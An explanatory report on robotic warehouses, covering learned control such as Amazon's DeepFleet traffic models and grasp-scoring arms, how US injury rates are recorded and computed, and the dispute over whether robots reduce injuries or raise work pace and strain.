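# Safety lessons from learning-based control in automated warehouses and logistics

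## How robotic warehouses work and how their injuries are counted

In a robotic warehouse, robots bring goods or whole shelves to workers, or pick and sort items themselves. Amazon, the largest operator, entered the field in 2012, when it paid $775 million for Kiva Systems, a maker of driverless vehicles that carried shelves to human pickers. By mid-2025 it had deployed its millionth robot, in a network of more than 300 buildings, according to The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025). Engineers once wrote all the rules that controlled such machines, but some decisions now come from learned control, which relies wholly or partly on a model trained on data. A half-ton robot can crush a foot with either kind of control, so most of what a newcomer needs to know about people and warehouse robots concerns automation in general.

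### One order and the machines it meets

No single building contains every machine described here. The route below is a composite, drawn mostly from Amazon's sites.

Suppose a customer orders a toy that is stored on one of many tall shelves in a fenced area. The fleet manager, the software that assigns tasks and routes to all the robots on a site, sends a low, flat robot to fetch the shelf. The robot drives under the shelf, lifts it and carries it to a station at the edge of the area. Amazon's Hercules robots lift up to 1,250 pounds and its Titans up to 2,500. The robots follow grid lines of stickers on the floor, and according to Amazon's *Meet Proteus*, a central controller assigns each robot its path.

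The worker stands at a station outside the robots' area, takes the toy from the shelf and waits for the next shelf. Because the robot brings the shelves, the worker no longer walks between them but still has to reach and lift. Pace, the number of items or movements an employer expects from a worker in a given time, now depends partly on how quickly shelves arrive.

People enter the fenced field when something goes wrong. Fortune (2019) described Amanda Taillon, an Amazon worker in Connecticut who went into the cage to pick up fallen toys or clear traffic jams (in the worst jams, called deadlock, robots wait for one another in a circle). She wore a light-up belt that signalled to nearby robots. Amazon describes a vest with the same purpose at a Californian site. The wearer activates an "access path", and the robots slow down or change their routes to avoid it. About 25 to 30 people per shift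 there wear one, and no one else may enter the field.

Groceries are often stored in a different structure, a grid of deep stacks of bins, where robots run along the top and lift out the ones required. The British company Ocado built such a warehouse at Andover, in southern England, and a fire destroyed it in February 2019. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Service's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) describes two grids, one of them chilled, each about 120 metres long, 80 wide and 6 high, with over 500 robots on the site. The grids were "not designed for human access", and people come close to the robots only to repair or recover one.

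After someone packs the toy, the parcel goes to a picking arm. Amazon's Robin arms find each parcel with cameras and other sensors, then lift it with suction rods, as GeekWire saw in Texas. The arm sets the parcel on a Pegasus, a knee-high robot with a small conveyor on its back, which reads codes in the floor and drives to the loading docks, where people load the orders onto a truck. At a warehouse in Mt. Juliet, Tennessee, Fortune (2024) found the Robins in their own fenced section. People have reason to step inside when a parcel drops or a suction tool needs attention.

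The remaining machines work without a fence. An automated guided vehicle (AGV) is a driverless vehicle, such as a robotic forklift, that follows fixed or programmed routes. If a pallet blocks the aisle, the AGV waits until someone moves it. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR) plans its own way around such obstacles. Either may share aisles with pedestrians and forklift drivers, who then routinely cross the robots' paths throughout the shift.

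Amazon was late to let robots share floors with workers. Wessling (2022), in *Amazon testing robots to transport oversized items in fulfillment centers*, reported that the company had more than half a million robots but still kept them behind physical or virtual barriers, away from floors crowded with pillars and moving pallets. Proteus, which Amazon introduced that year as its first fully autonomous mobile robot, works outside these barriers. Fortune reported in 2024 that employees were not confident that an approaching robot had detected them, so Amazon gave its puck-shaped robots "eyes" that look up at workers. *Trends in Robotics Research in Occupational Safety and Health* found that most research on robot safety concerned manufacturing, and listed warehouses among the places that still lacked intensive study.

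Journalists use the terms automated guided vehicle (AGV) and autonomous mobile robot (AMR) loosely, so the same machine may be called either. A worker's exposure depends more on whether a barrier separates the worker from the robots, and how often the job requires crossing it, than on the label.

### What moves the robot and what stops it

Control engineers distinguish between task control and safety functions, which a single robot performs at the same time. Task control gets the work done, for example by choosing a route or a grasp. A safety function is a part of the control system whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury.

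When an autonomous mobile robot (AMR) carries a cart down a shared aisle, software picks its route by weighing distance against traffic. A laser scanner at the front of the robot scans the floor ahead. If it detects anything within a set distance, a circuit that works independently of the route planner cuts the drive and applies the brakes. This automatic halt is called a protective stop. The robot may run into someone if the stopping circuit fails, whereas a planner failure makes the cart arrive late or at the wrong door.

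Task control still affects safety because it usually sets the robot's speed. A robot moving at speed *v*, with a reaction delay *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. For example, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 2.4 metres, while one moving at half that speed needs 0.7 metres. If someone steps out from behind a shelf one metre ahead, the slower robot stops in time but the faster one hits them, even though the stopping circuit works correctly in both cases. A safety system therefore has to limit speed or detect obstacles far enough ahead to stop the robot from the highest speed the planner can command.

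Amazon's vest is harder to classify as task control or a safety function. Its signal makes robots slow down or reroute, which is ordinarily done by task control, and Amazon says the vest uses AI as well as sensors. Retail Gazette reported that it works with the obstacle avoidance already on the robots. The vest is an extra layer of protection if that onboard system would stop a robot anyway, but the rerouting is a safety function in any situation where nothing else would stop the robot.

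Learned control models also differ in whether they keep changing once in use. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, and engineers can then freeze those numbers before deployment. Barring deliberate randomness, a frozen model gives the same output for the same input even years later, so earlier test results remain valid for the conditions tested. They may be a poor guide to current performance if the site has since changed its packaging or moved its aisles.

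A model update replaces or retrains a model that is already in use. Some operators may do this in batches, running a fixed model between releases; a system can also adjust itself continuously from what its robots encounter. In both cases the existing tests were run on an earlier model, but batches give engineers a point at which to test again. Public statements often don't specify the method. Amazon vice president Scott Dressner said that the company's fleet-routing model would "learn over time", which could describe either one. John Howard, a longtime director of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety, discussed the problem in slides published by CIHC (2025), a Californian industrial-hygiene council. He was concerned that when algorithms can change their decision logic during operation, designers, employers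 and workers struggle to understand how they produce their results.

### How the United States counts injuries

US employers log injuries under rules from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Under eCFR's *General recording criteria*, a work injury is recordable if it leads to death, days away from work, restricted work or a transfer to another job, medical treatment beyond first aid, or loss of consciousness. A few diagnoses, such as a cracked bone, are recordable even without any of these outcomes.

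The line between first aid and medical treatment matters a good deal in warehouses, where a strain may build up over weeks. OSHA counts only the treatments on its list as first aid. The list includes hot and cold therapy, elastic bandages, massage and non-prescription drugs at non-prescription strength, but not stitches or physical therapy. A picker's sore shoulder therefore goes unrecorded if the picker ices it and keeps working, but it becomes a recordable injury once a clinician sends the picker to physical therapy.

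Recordable injuries divide by what happens next:

- A lost-time injury keeps the worker off work for at least a day, not counting the day it happened. The employer enters the number of calendar days, and may stop at 180. Days that a doctor recommended at home count even if the worker came in.
- A restricted-duty injury leaves the person at work on lighter or different tasks. The worker cannot do some routine part of the job, meaning anything they normally do at least once a week, or cannot work the full shift. Working more slowly is not enough.
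- Other recordable cases need medical treatment, or meet another of the criteria, without affecting the worker's duties or attendance.

The same back strain can be counted in either of the first two categories. It is a lost-time case if the worker spends the week at home, and a restricted-duty case if the worker spends it checking labels at a desk. An employer with plenty of desk work can therefore lower its lost-time figures without preventing any injuries.

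To compare sites of different sizes, safety staff convert cases into an injury rate. The formula appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm’s Incidence Rate for Safety Management*:

injury rate = (cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the result is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers a year. Hours worked exclude holidays and sick leave, even when paid. The official figures include work-related illnesses as well as injuries.

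For example, a warehouse with 12 recordable cases and 600,000 hours worked in a year has a rate of 4.0 (12 × 200,000 ÷ 600,000). If five of the 12 were lost-time cases, four restricted-duty and three other, the same formula gives rates of 1.7, 1.3 and 1.0.

The workers' compensation lawyer Gelman (2026), citing the official release in *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*, reported a 2025 rate of 2.3 across US private industry. That comparison alone doesn't make a rate of 4.0 alarming, because the Bureau advises comparing firms of similar size doing similar work, and even their rates can vary widely. In the Bureau's example of mid-sized makers of construction machinery, a quarter of establishments have rates of 1.9 or less, while the top quarter starts at about 11.3.

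Automation can change both the hours worked and the goods shipped per hour, which affects how the injury rate should be read. If the warehouse automates and ships the same goods with 400,000 hours of labour, and again logs 12 cases, its rate rises to 6.0 even though no more people were hurt. If it instead keeps its 600,000 hours and 12 cases but ships twice as many parcels, the rate stays at 4.0 while injuries per parcel fall by half. The rate measures risk per hour of work, so it is the right measure for someone deciding whether to take the job but a poor measure of the harm per delivery.

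### What the count leaves out

Injury figures omit some cases that should be counted. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics investigated undercounting in its national survey, research in Washington state found that the survey had captured around 70 percent of eligible compensation claims. Confusion over the recording rules was one cause. In November 2026, the Labor Department's inspector general pointed to missing employer injury data at OSHA, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). Comparisons between robotic and conventional warehouses would be fair only if both undercounted injuries at the same rate.

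A larger gap for research on robots is that the annual summary has no column for them. On the incident form, employers describe in free text what the worker was doing, what happened, and what object or substance directly harmed the worker (OSHA, 2024). A robot is therefore recorded only if the person filling in the form mentions it. That person will probably mention a robot that ran over a worker's foot, but if a worker strained their back at a station that robots supply, they would naturally name a box as the cause. As a result, the records tend to show the role of robots in collisions but not in strains caused by a faster pace.

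In 2019 NIOSH said that the frequency of robot-related injuries was hard to establish because there were no standard codes for them (quoted in Claims Journal, 2019). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Request for Comment* introduced a 2020 draft of new national injury codes, which added categories for newer technologies such as drones and self-driving vehicles. Even with better codes, an injury can be coded only in as much detail as the employer's description provides.

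Researchers have had to search the text instead. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched a state claims database for a long list of keywords and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and found that 1,076 involved a robot. Only 64 of those involved a mobile robot, and four came from the sector that includes warehousing. Those small numbers are weak evidence of how dangerous warehouse robots are, since most very large employers insure themselves and so are not in the database. The search would also miss a claim that mentioned only a "drive unit", GeekWire's term for the Pegasus. The team could not calculate rates because it lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. Layne, also of NIOSH, used a keyword search to find robot-related deaths.

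None of these records has a standard entry for whether a trained model or a fixed program was controlling the machine. Injury rates can provide some evidence about what happens when a warehouse automates, but they cannot by themselves separate the effect of learned control from the effects of automation in general.

Amazon says its robots spare workers repetitive lifting, stacking and turning, but *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* describes robots that brought goods faster and so made people lift faster, with little time for their muscles to rest. Another dispute is whether learned control can be relied on to protect the people around it or always needs a separate safety system.

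## What learned control does in warehouses

Most learned models in working warehouses help a robot choose among options, such as which parcel to lift first. Conventional software usually produces the options and checks the chosen one before the robot moves. Robotic arms are the best-documented case because Amazon has published production results for them since 2023. Far less is public about the learned models that help manage whole fleets of vehicles, including the best known, Amazon's DeepFleet.

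### How DeepFleet predicts traffic

Amazon announced DeepFleet in mid-2025 and compared it to a traffic management system for a congested city. DeepFleet is a set of four models, each of which predicts what the robots on a warehouse floor will do next from their recent movements.

Amazon trained a model to predict how its robots will move, although it wrote the algorithms they follow and could in principle simulate them. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* explains that simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time takes too much computing power, and that the fleet already uses all the available computing time to optimise its plans. The trained model can quickly estimate how traffic will develop. Amazon also expects that learning to predict robots' positions will teach the model enough about traffic to help with other problems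 in running a fleet, just as learning to predict the next word in a text prepares chatbots for many other tasks.

*DeepFleet* (Agaskar, Siva and colleagues, 2025) describes training data from hundreds of thousands of robots in Amazon's warehouses. The data include each robot's position, the direction it faces, its destination and whether it is carrying anything. Each floor is represented as a network of fixed locations, and at each step a robot can move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. Some floors store shelves and others sort parcels. Traffic jams can form on storage floors because the shelves leave robots little room to pass, and on sorting floors when a rush of parcels for one drop-off point causes a queue.

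The four models differ mainly in how they represent the floor:

- The robot-centric model predicts one robot's next action from its surroundings, which include the 30 nearest robots and the 100 nearest objects, such as shelves. A programmed step then applies the predicted actions one robot at a time. If another robot has already reserved the space, the robot waits.
- The robot-floor model also predicts each robot's next action, but it can draw on the state of the whole floor and of every other robot.
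- The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel. It predicts the next picture, much as a video model would.
- The graph-floor model treats the floor as a network of locations joined by permitted movements. Information spreads along the links, so a jam several aisles away can affect a prediction.

Agaskar and colleagues tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors, which they had kept out of training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds, using its earlier predictions as input for later ones. The team then measured position error, the average distance between the predicted and real paths, after adjusting for predictions that put a robot on the right path slightly early or late.

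Congestion delay error measures how far a model's prediction is from the actual share of travel time that robots lose because other robots are in the way. If a set of trips takes 100 minutes but would take 80 on an otherwise empty floor, congestion accounts for 20% of the time. A model that predicts 19% has a relative error of 5%.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error (metres) | Congestion delay error |
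|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.68 | 3.40% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.11 | 9.60% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.02 | 186.56% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.75 | 14.22% |

The robot-centric model did best overall, although the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. The image-floor model did badly, and its predicted robot positions jumped widely from one second to the next. Agaskar and colleagues concluded that giving every robot a view of the whole floor wastes a model's capacity, since most of the useful information is about nearby traffic. But the models differed greatly in size, and the robot-centric model also had the most training data, so its design may not fully explain why it did best.

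An average position error of almost nine metres may be good enough for forecasting a traffic jam, but it is too large to tell whether a robot is about to hit someone. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes moderately can stop in about 2.4 metres, so any system that protects people has to be much more precise. The inputs that Agaskar and colleagues describe also cover only robots, goods and the floor, not people. The team mentions that the robot-floor model could take in no-go zones, which might one day represent an area that a worker has entered.

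### What supports the claimed 10% gain

Amazon announced that DeepFleet "will improve robot fleet travel efficiency by 10%". A later Amazon Science article described the 10% gain as current, stating that DeepFleet "can already help assign tasks to our robots" and route them around congestion. But the same article ends by describing congestion forecasting as the initial use and assigning robots to tasks as a longer-term goal. Neither account explains which sites Amazon measured, for how long, or what it compared them with.

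The research paper tests its predictions against recordings and includes no live trial. It describes applications for Amazon's warehouses as still in development. Its results are good evidence that a model can forecast congestion a minute ahead, but they don't show whether robots finish their trips sooner when a fleet manager acts on the forecasts. Once the fleet manager starts rerouting robots to avoid a predicted jam, the traffic no longer follows the patterns in the recordings, and the forecasts may become less accurate.

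Other work from Amazon shows how much of a fleet's planning can remain conventional. Some floors store shelves in dense blocks, so robots may have to move several shelves to reach the one that a worker needs. Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, describe a planner that uses A\*, a standard search algorithm, to find the cheapest sequence of moves. The cost of a plan is

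cost = α × slides + β × lifts + γ × removals

where a slide moves a shelf to the next space, a lift picks one up and a removal sends one to another block. With a low γ, the planner sends obstructing shelves away and adds to the traffic in the lanes. With a high γ, it shuffles them within the block, which keeps the lanes clear but can take longer.

The best value of γ varies with the site and the time of day, so Tokekar and colleagues tested a controller that adjusts γ while the robots work. In some runs it also adjusted the permitted queue at each station. The controller raises and lowers the setting slowly, in a cycle of about 52 minutes, checks whether the number of shelves retrieved rises and falls with it, and shifts the setting in the direction that retrieves more. In simulations of floors with hundreds to more than a thousand robots, this retrieved 5.0% more shelves on average than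 fixed settings carried over from a different floor or fleet size. The gain was 8.4% when half the stations closed partway through.

This controller contains no trained model, so it isn't strictly learned control, but it would raise the same testing problem as a model that retrains itself continuously. It also optimizes only the number of shelves retrieved, without accounting for how hard the people at the stations are working. A hand-tuned planner with the same goal would have the same limitation.

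*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) uses a trained policy to decide which robots get priority and a conventional planner to find the routes. The method has so far been tested only in simulation.

### How an arm chooses a grasp

Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, describe how the system behind Amazon's Robin arms chooses which parcel to lift from a pile on a conveyor:

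1. A trained vision model outlines the parcels in a camera image and labels their material, such as a rigid box or a soft bag.
2. Software generates candidate grasps. Each consists of a point on a parcel, an angle for the tool and a choice of which of its eight suction cups to switch on.
3. Another trained model estimates the probability that each grasp will succeed.
4. Conventional software goes down the ranked list until it finds a grasp that the arm can reach without a collision, and the arm carries it out.

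The model that scores the grasps is a large set of decision trees. It uses measurements such as the parcel's height, the flatness of its surface and the number of suction cups in use. Amazon trained it on about 395,000 earlier picks, including extra failures because they would otherwise have been rare in the data. The team preferred trees to a neural network that judges the raw image, partly because trees can score many grasps quickly and make it easier for engineers to work out why a pick failed.

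Li and colleagues compared learned scoring with hand-written rules, such as taking the highest parcel first, over about 1.16 million picks per method. The best set of rules succeeded in 92.3% of picks and the best learned method in 93.7%, about 19% fewer failures. A version that combined learned scores with one of the rules went into production and handled over 200 million parcels with a 98% success rate. Later that year, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) reported in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* that the fleet had handled over 2 billion parcels, with up to 6 million a day.

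The decision-tree study also compared a model trained on older data with one trained on newer data. It measured how often each model gave a random successful pick a higher score than a random failed one, so guessing would score 0.5. On picks near the centre of the parcel, the older model scored 0.725 and the newer one 0.755. When the picks could be anywhere on the parcel, the older model did about as well or slightly better, at 0.807 against 0.802. The newer data set was also larger, so the improvement near the centre may not be due to recency alone. An operator would need to test an update on every kind of pick the arm makes, because an average could hide a loss in one of them.

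Amazon has since added a model that slightly shifts a proposed grasp before the arm attempts it. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this in test cells, with a million picks for each method. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%. Picks that lifted more than one parcel rose from 0.84% to 0.89%, perhaps because a better grip also holds on to a neighbouring parcel.

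Loose products are harder to grasp than parcels because they may be round, transparent or fragile. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the decision trees with a large neural network that takes in colour and depth images of these products. After about 17,000 live picks in one week, the researchers estimated that the network could reduce dropped items by 41% compared with the previous method. Hand-written software still generated the candidate grasps.

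The reverse task, putting products away, is even harder. An Amazon robot now pushes items into crowded fabric shelves with elastic bands across the front. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a version in which trained vision models estimate the free space behind the bands, while engineers programmed the movements, such as sweeping items aside with a thin metal plank. Programmed constraints also keep heavy items off high shelves. The robot gives priority to overhead shelves, which spares people from using a stepladder. Automation would bring that benefit even if engineers had programmed every decision.

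Hudson and colleagues also tested a learned model that predicts which item will fit in which space, and it raised the robot's speed from 308 to 326 items an hour. Up to 5% of the time, the system accepts tighter fits than usual or picks a feasible movement at random to gather training data on unfamiliar situations. These experiments create a hazard that does come from learning, since a fixed program doesn't need them. The hazard is tolerable when the likely result is a dropped toy, but it would be much harder to defend in a vehicle that shares an aisle with people.

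### What happens when a grasp fails

Many failures only cause delays. If a parcel falls back onto the conveyor, the arm tries again, and if the stowing robot still holds an item that won't fit, it sends the item back for another attempt. Failures that leave something on the floor are more serious. According to Li and colleagues, a parcel that lands outside the conveyor may block the cell, and a person has to intervene. Wang and colleagues write that a fallen item can get in the way of nearby robots.

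The stowing robot has the clearest record, because people checked the outcome of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. It succeeded in 85.86% of them. It failed to stow the item but kept hold of it in 9.31%, something fell to the floor in 3.77%, and the robot damaged an item in 0.24%. The remaining 0.82% were lesser faults, such as an item sticking out of its shelf.

The robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. If the drop rate was similar that month, each robot dropped roughly ten items an hour. One person can collect several in a single trip, but Hudson and colleagues report that dropped and damaged items needed human attention, and they wanted far fewer of both before expanding further.

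A bad grasp matters to workers mainly because it gives them a reason to approach an arm that would otherwise work alone. Their safety then depends on whether the arm stops and stays stopped, not on how it chose the grasp. Arms that follow hand-written rules also drop things, and Amazon's tests suggest that they fail more often. The hazard belongs to automation in general, and better learned control could reduce how often workers face it.

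Better models won't prevent every failure. Li and colleagues, in the 2023 study of Robin, traced a sizeable share of failures to causes the model had no information about, such as worn suction cups. Maintenance would prevent more of these failures than retraining would.

### Newer deployments and their readiness

Other companies now use models that control more of the movement. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and produces the robot's movements directly. Nomagic, a robotics company, says its model halved the number of robot errors that needed a person's help at its logistics customers (Kahn, 2026, *Nomagic AI lab led by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*). The company also says the model is running in live warehouses (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). Fewer such errors should mean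 fewer visits to the robot, much as with Amazon's arms.

Deployments are also spreading to other jobs. PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026) reports that MS Direct, a Swiss logistics company that moves over 32 million items a year, uses a robot from the German company Sereact that can pick products it wasn't trained on. Evertiq's *Ambi, Pickle deliver integrated physical AI solution for logistics* (2026) describes a site where one company's robots unload trailers and another's stack the packages. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reported in November that the logistics company GXO plans to introduce up to 1,000 over four years, but only if trials succeed.

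*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, a March 2026 survey by Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, examines how ready such models are for industry. Two of the three work at Siemens, which makes industrial control systems. The survey defines a robotic foundation model as one that adapts to new tasks or new robots with little extra engineering, a definition it applies to vision-language-action models. Robin's grasp scoring would probably fall into a lower category in the survey's scheme, for models that solve one problem on one type of hardware.

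The team drew eleven broad requirements from the literature on industrial use and broke them down into 149 criteria. Some concern the model itself and others the tools and support around it. The team applied every criterion to 324 models that can handle objects, which made 48,276 decisions. A language model helped make these decisions, and the team checked its ratings against those of experts.

Kube and colleagues found industrial maturity "limited and uneven". Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria, and most did well on a few requirements but did not cover the rest. They argue that further progress depends less on benchmark scores than on combining safety, fast response, reliable perception and affordable installation in one system that others can audit.

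The survey's low ratings are compatible with the improvement that Nomagic reports. A warehouse can use a model that meets few of the 149 criteria if the job is narrow and other equipment makes up for what the model lacks, including by protecting people. The ratings matter more to anyone who wants to remove that equipment or move a model from a closed cell to a floor shared with people.

### Which functions are learned

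The published accounts of these systems don't describe any trained model that is used to stop a robot for a person. The closest use of learning is in detecting people, as with Amazon's vest.

| Function | Is learning in use? | What a wrong output does to a person nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | Yes, at Amazon and other companies | Little directly, as long as people stay out of the arm's reach. A dropped item may bring someone into the cell. |
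| Task assignment | Unclear. Amazon calls it both a current use of DeepFleet and a longer-term goal. | Shelves may reach a worker too quickly or at the wrong station, which affects the pace of work. |
| Routing | Amazon says that DeepFleet already steers robots around congestion. The published tests use recordings or simulations. | A jam may bring someone into the robots' area. In a shared aisle, a robot may head towards a person, who then depends on the protective stop. |
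| Detecting people | Yes, in Amazon's vest, according to the company | A robot may hit someone it has failed to detect, unless another device stops it. A false alarm mostly costs time. |
| Stopping | Absent from the published accounts | The robot may strike or crush the person. |

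## Two views of how robots affect workers' injuries

The dispute over whether warehouse robots reduce or increase workers' injuries is mostly about strained backs and shoulders, not collisions. One side emphasises the walking and lifting that robots take over, while the other emphasises that the work left for people is faster and less varied. Both arguments concern automation in general, because shelves that arrive too quickly can strain a picker's shoulder whether a trained model or a fixed program sends them.

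### The case that robots spare workers

ITIF's *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch* contains a typical version of the first argument. ITIF is a US think tank that wants government to promote automation. Its reasoning rests on three premises:

1. Many warehouse injuries come from falls, overexertion and repetitive motion.
2. Robots can take over much of the work behind them, such as walking to distant shelves, unloading trucks and bending into bins.
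3. A task cannot injure someone who no longer does it.

Injuries should therefore fall as robots do more. ITIF puts the 2021 injury rate in general warehousing at 5.5, double the average for private employers. It also mentions a worker who stopped taking sick leave for back pain after switching to an automated forklift. That story comes from a survey in which warehouse workers named safety as their main reason for optimism about automation, so it is better evidence of workers' hopes than of injury rates.

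Amazon makes the same case for its own machines. In its March 2026 safety update, the company credited two parcel-handling arms, Robin and Cardinal, with helping to lift and place packages, and Proteus with reducing the need to push or pull heavy carts. Robin uses a trained model to choose its grasps, so learned control is partly responsible for any lifting Robin spares workers, but Amazon doesn't estimate how much.

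The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that the rest of the job gets no harder. A picker who no longer has to walk might spend the extra time picking more items. Amazon's best answer is its injury record. Between 2019 and 2025, the recordable injury rate in its US warehouses fell by 39% and the lost-time injury rate fell by 79%, although the lost-time rate did not improve in the final year. In its US delivery network, the two rates fell by 59% and 81%.

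Amazon had used earlier figures in its public reply to a 2024 Senate report that blamed its injuries on speed. The company argued that if speed caused injuries, injuries should have risen as deliveries became faster. Instead, from 2019 to 2023, its US recordable rate fell by 28% and its lost-time rate by 75%.

Amazon hasn't shown that people worked faster while injuries fell, which would make this argument strong. The argument relies on delivery speed, which Amazon says it increased by storing products closer to customers and removing steps along the way, not by "pushing people harder". If so, delivery speed is a poor guide to the pace at a workstation, and the trend can't show whether pace causes injuries. Amazon also spent more than $2.5 billion on safety over the longer period, including on better packing stations, and those improvements could have outweighed any harm from a faster pace.

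### The case that robots wear workers out

Critics accept that robots remove some tasks, but argue that employers fill the time saved with more of the others. Wired's *Amazon’s Safe New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem*, citing company records that the news organisation Reveal obtained, describes the suspected cause as managers raising quotas after robots arrive. The full argument has four premises:

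1. Robots bring goods to workers faster than workers could fetch them on foot.
2. Managers raise the expected pace to match.
3. The person's job shrinks to a few movements, such as turning, reaching and placing, which they repeat all shift.
4. Strains become more likely the more often, and the longer, someone repeats a movement.

On this view, strain injuries rise even as workers walk and carry less.

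Repetitions can increase without anyone's hands moving faster. Suppose a picker with a cart handles 100 items an hour, spending 36 minutes walking and 24 minutes handling the items, or 14.4 seconds on each. If robots remove the walking and the picker handles items at the same speed for the whole hour, the total rises to 250. This spares the picker's legs but gives their arms and back two and a half times as much work.

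ITIF's evidence that robots raise productivity supports the critics' first premise. It cites a consultancy's 2012 review of Kiva's robots, which found that pickers using them were two to three times as productive as pickers who placed items on conveyors, and five times as productive as pickers with carts. ITIF also praises SmartPac, a machine that seals small items in envelopes, as one of two machines that raise packers' productivity four to five times. Amazon workers told Senate investigators that they had to load SmartPac up to 600 times an hour, or once every six seconds. At that rate, a worker would load it 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks. A whiteboard at one site listed expected hourly rates of 600 for SmartPac and 250 for packing small boxes.

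Those accounts appear in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions under its chairman, Bernie Sanders. The accounts attribute injuries to Amazon's pace rather than to robots as such, and describe pressure to work fast at sites with and without robots. Part of their support for the fourth premise comes from Amazon's own ergonomics procedure, which includes a chart that rates strain injuries "very likely" when a worker repeats a movement often and for much of a shift.

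The committee also questions how much robots reduce reaching. When a robot brings a tall shelf to a station, its pockets still range from ankle height to above a worker's head. Amazon says its software now directs people to pick and stow between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this has reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5% and on the shoulder by 7%. Switching workers between jobs during a shift can limit repetition, although some workers told the committee that sites did this inconsistently or rotated them only between the most strenuous jobs.

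The investigation lasted 18 months. Nearly 500 current and former workers described their experiences, and committee staff interviewed 135 people and toured two sites. Workers supplied more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos, and Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff. The committee complained that Amazon withheld much of the material requested, including all internal emails. Amazon says it cooperated in good faith, and dismisses the interviews as unverified anecdotes from about 0.018% of its frontline workforce.

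The main weakness is that these workers answered an appeal for experiences, and people with injuries or grievances were probably more likely to respond. The small percentage matters less, since even 135 people can represent a large workforce if investigators choose them at random. The workers' accounts are good evidence of how managers control pace, particularly where photographs or company documents support them, but much weaker evidence of how often people get hurt.

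### How Amazon sets and enforces pace

Amazon says it has no fixed quotas, only performance expectations based on what the team at each site achieves in a given week, adjusted for things like the season. The Senate HELP Committee regards this as a quota by another name. It describes three ways in which Amazon measures people who work at computer stations:

- **Hourly rate.** This is the number of tasks Amazon expects per hour. In robotic warehouses, workers reported expected rates of 220 to 350 items for stowing and 350 to 450 for picking. They learn the number from a screen, a whiteboard or a manager.
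- **Time per task.** Amazon calls the time between scans "takt time", a term from manufacturing. A timer on the screen restarts with each scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less, which works out at about 277 items an hour, and another had to average seven. Stretching, going to the toilet and dealing with a broken machine all counted towards the 13-second average.
- **Idle time.** Software records periods when a worker is inactive. Amazon calls unexplained inactivity "unknown idle time", and "time off task" once it exceeds an hour in a shift. In one case a worker explained 48 idle minutes as several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, and issued a written warning for the other 34.

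Managers then act on the measurements. At several sites, junior managers have to talk to the slowest workers every shift. On one form, they record whether a worker takes less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items. Many stations also have games in which workers advance by working faster. Amazon calls the games voluntary and denies that they are meant to speed people up, but according to an internal form, workers who use them become 20% more productive over time.

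Each week Amazon compares people who do the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face formal discipline. Repeated discipline can lead to dismissal, although Amazon says this rarely happens. New workers are exempt for their first 160 hours.

Because expected rates are based on what teams achieve, they can rise without anyone deciding to raise them. If new robots cut waiting time and most people pick more items, the expected rate goes up, and some workers will always be in the slowest 5%. This makes it more plausible that robots lead to a faster pace, even if no manager announces a higher quota. The same method would lower the expected rate if a whole site slowed down. In 2020, Amazon also singled out slow workers only if their rate was half the expected rate or less, which may have spared most of them. The committee could not establish whether that limit still applied.

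The robots determine little of this. They limit how fast someone can work, because workers can't pick from a shelf until it arrives, and in robotic warehouses the next shelf often arrives right after the last. Managers choose the expected rate, the target time per task, which pauses to excuse, and how to treat slow workers.

Managers can also decide how quickly the shelves arrive. Amazon can space them out using a method it calls "pod gapping". An internal team, Project Soteria, proposed waiting 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf, about as long as one pick takes at 300 picks an hour, but Amazon did not go ahead with the proposal.

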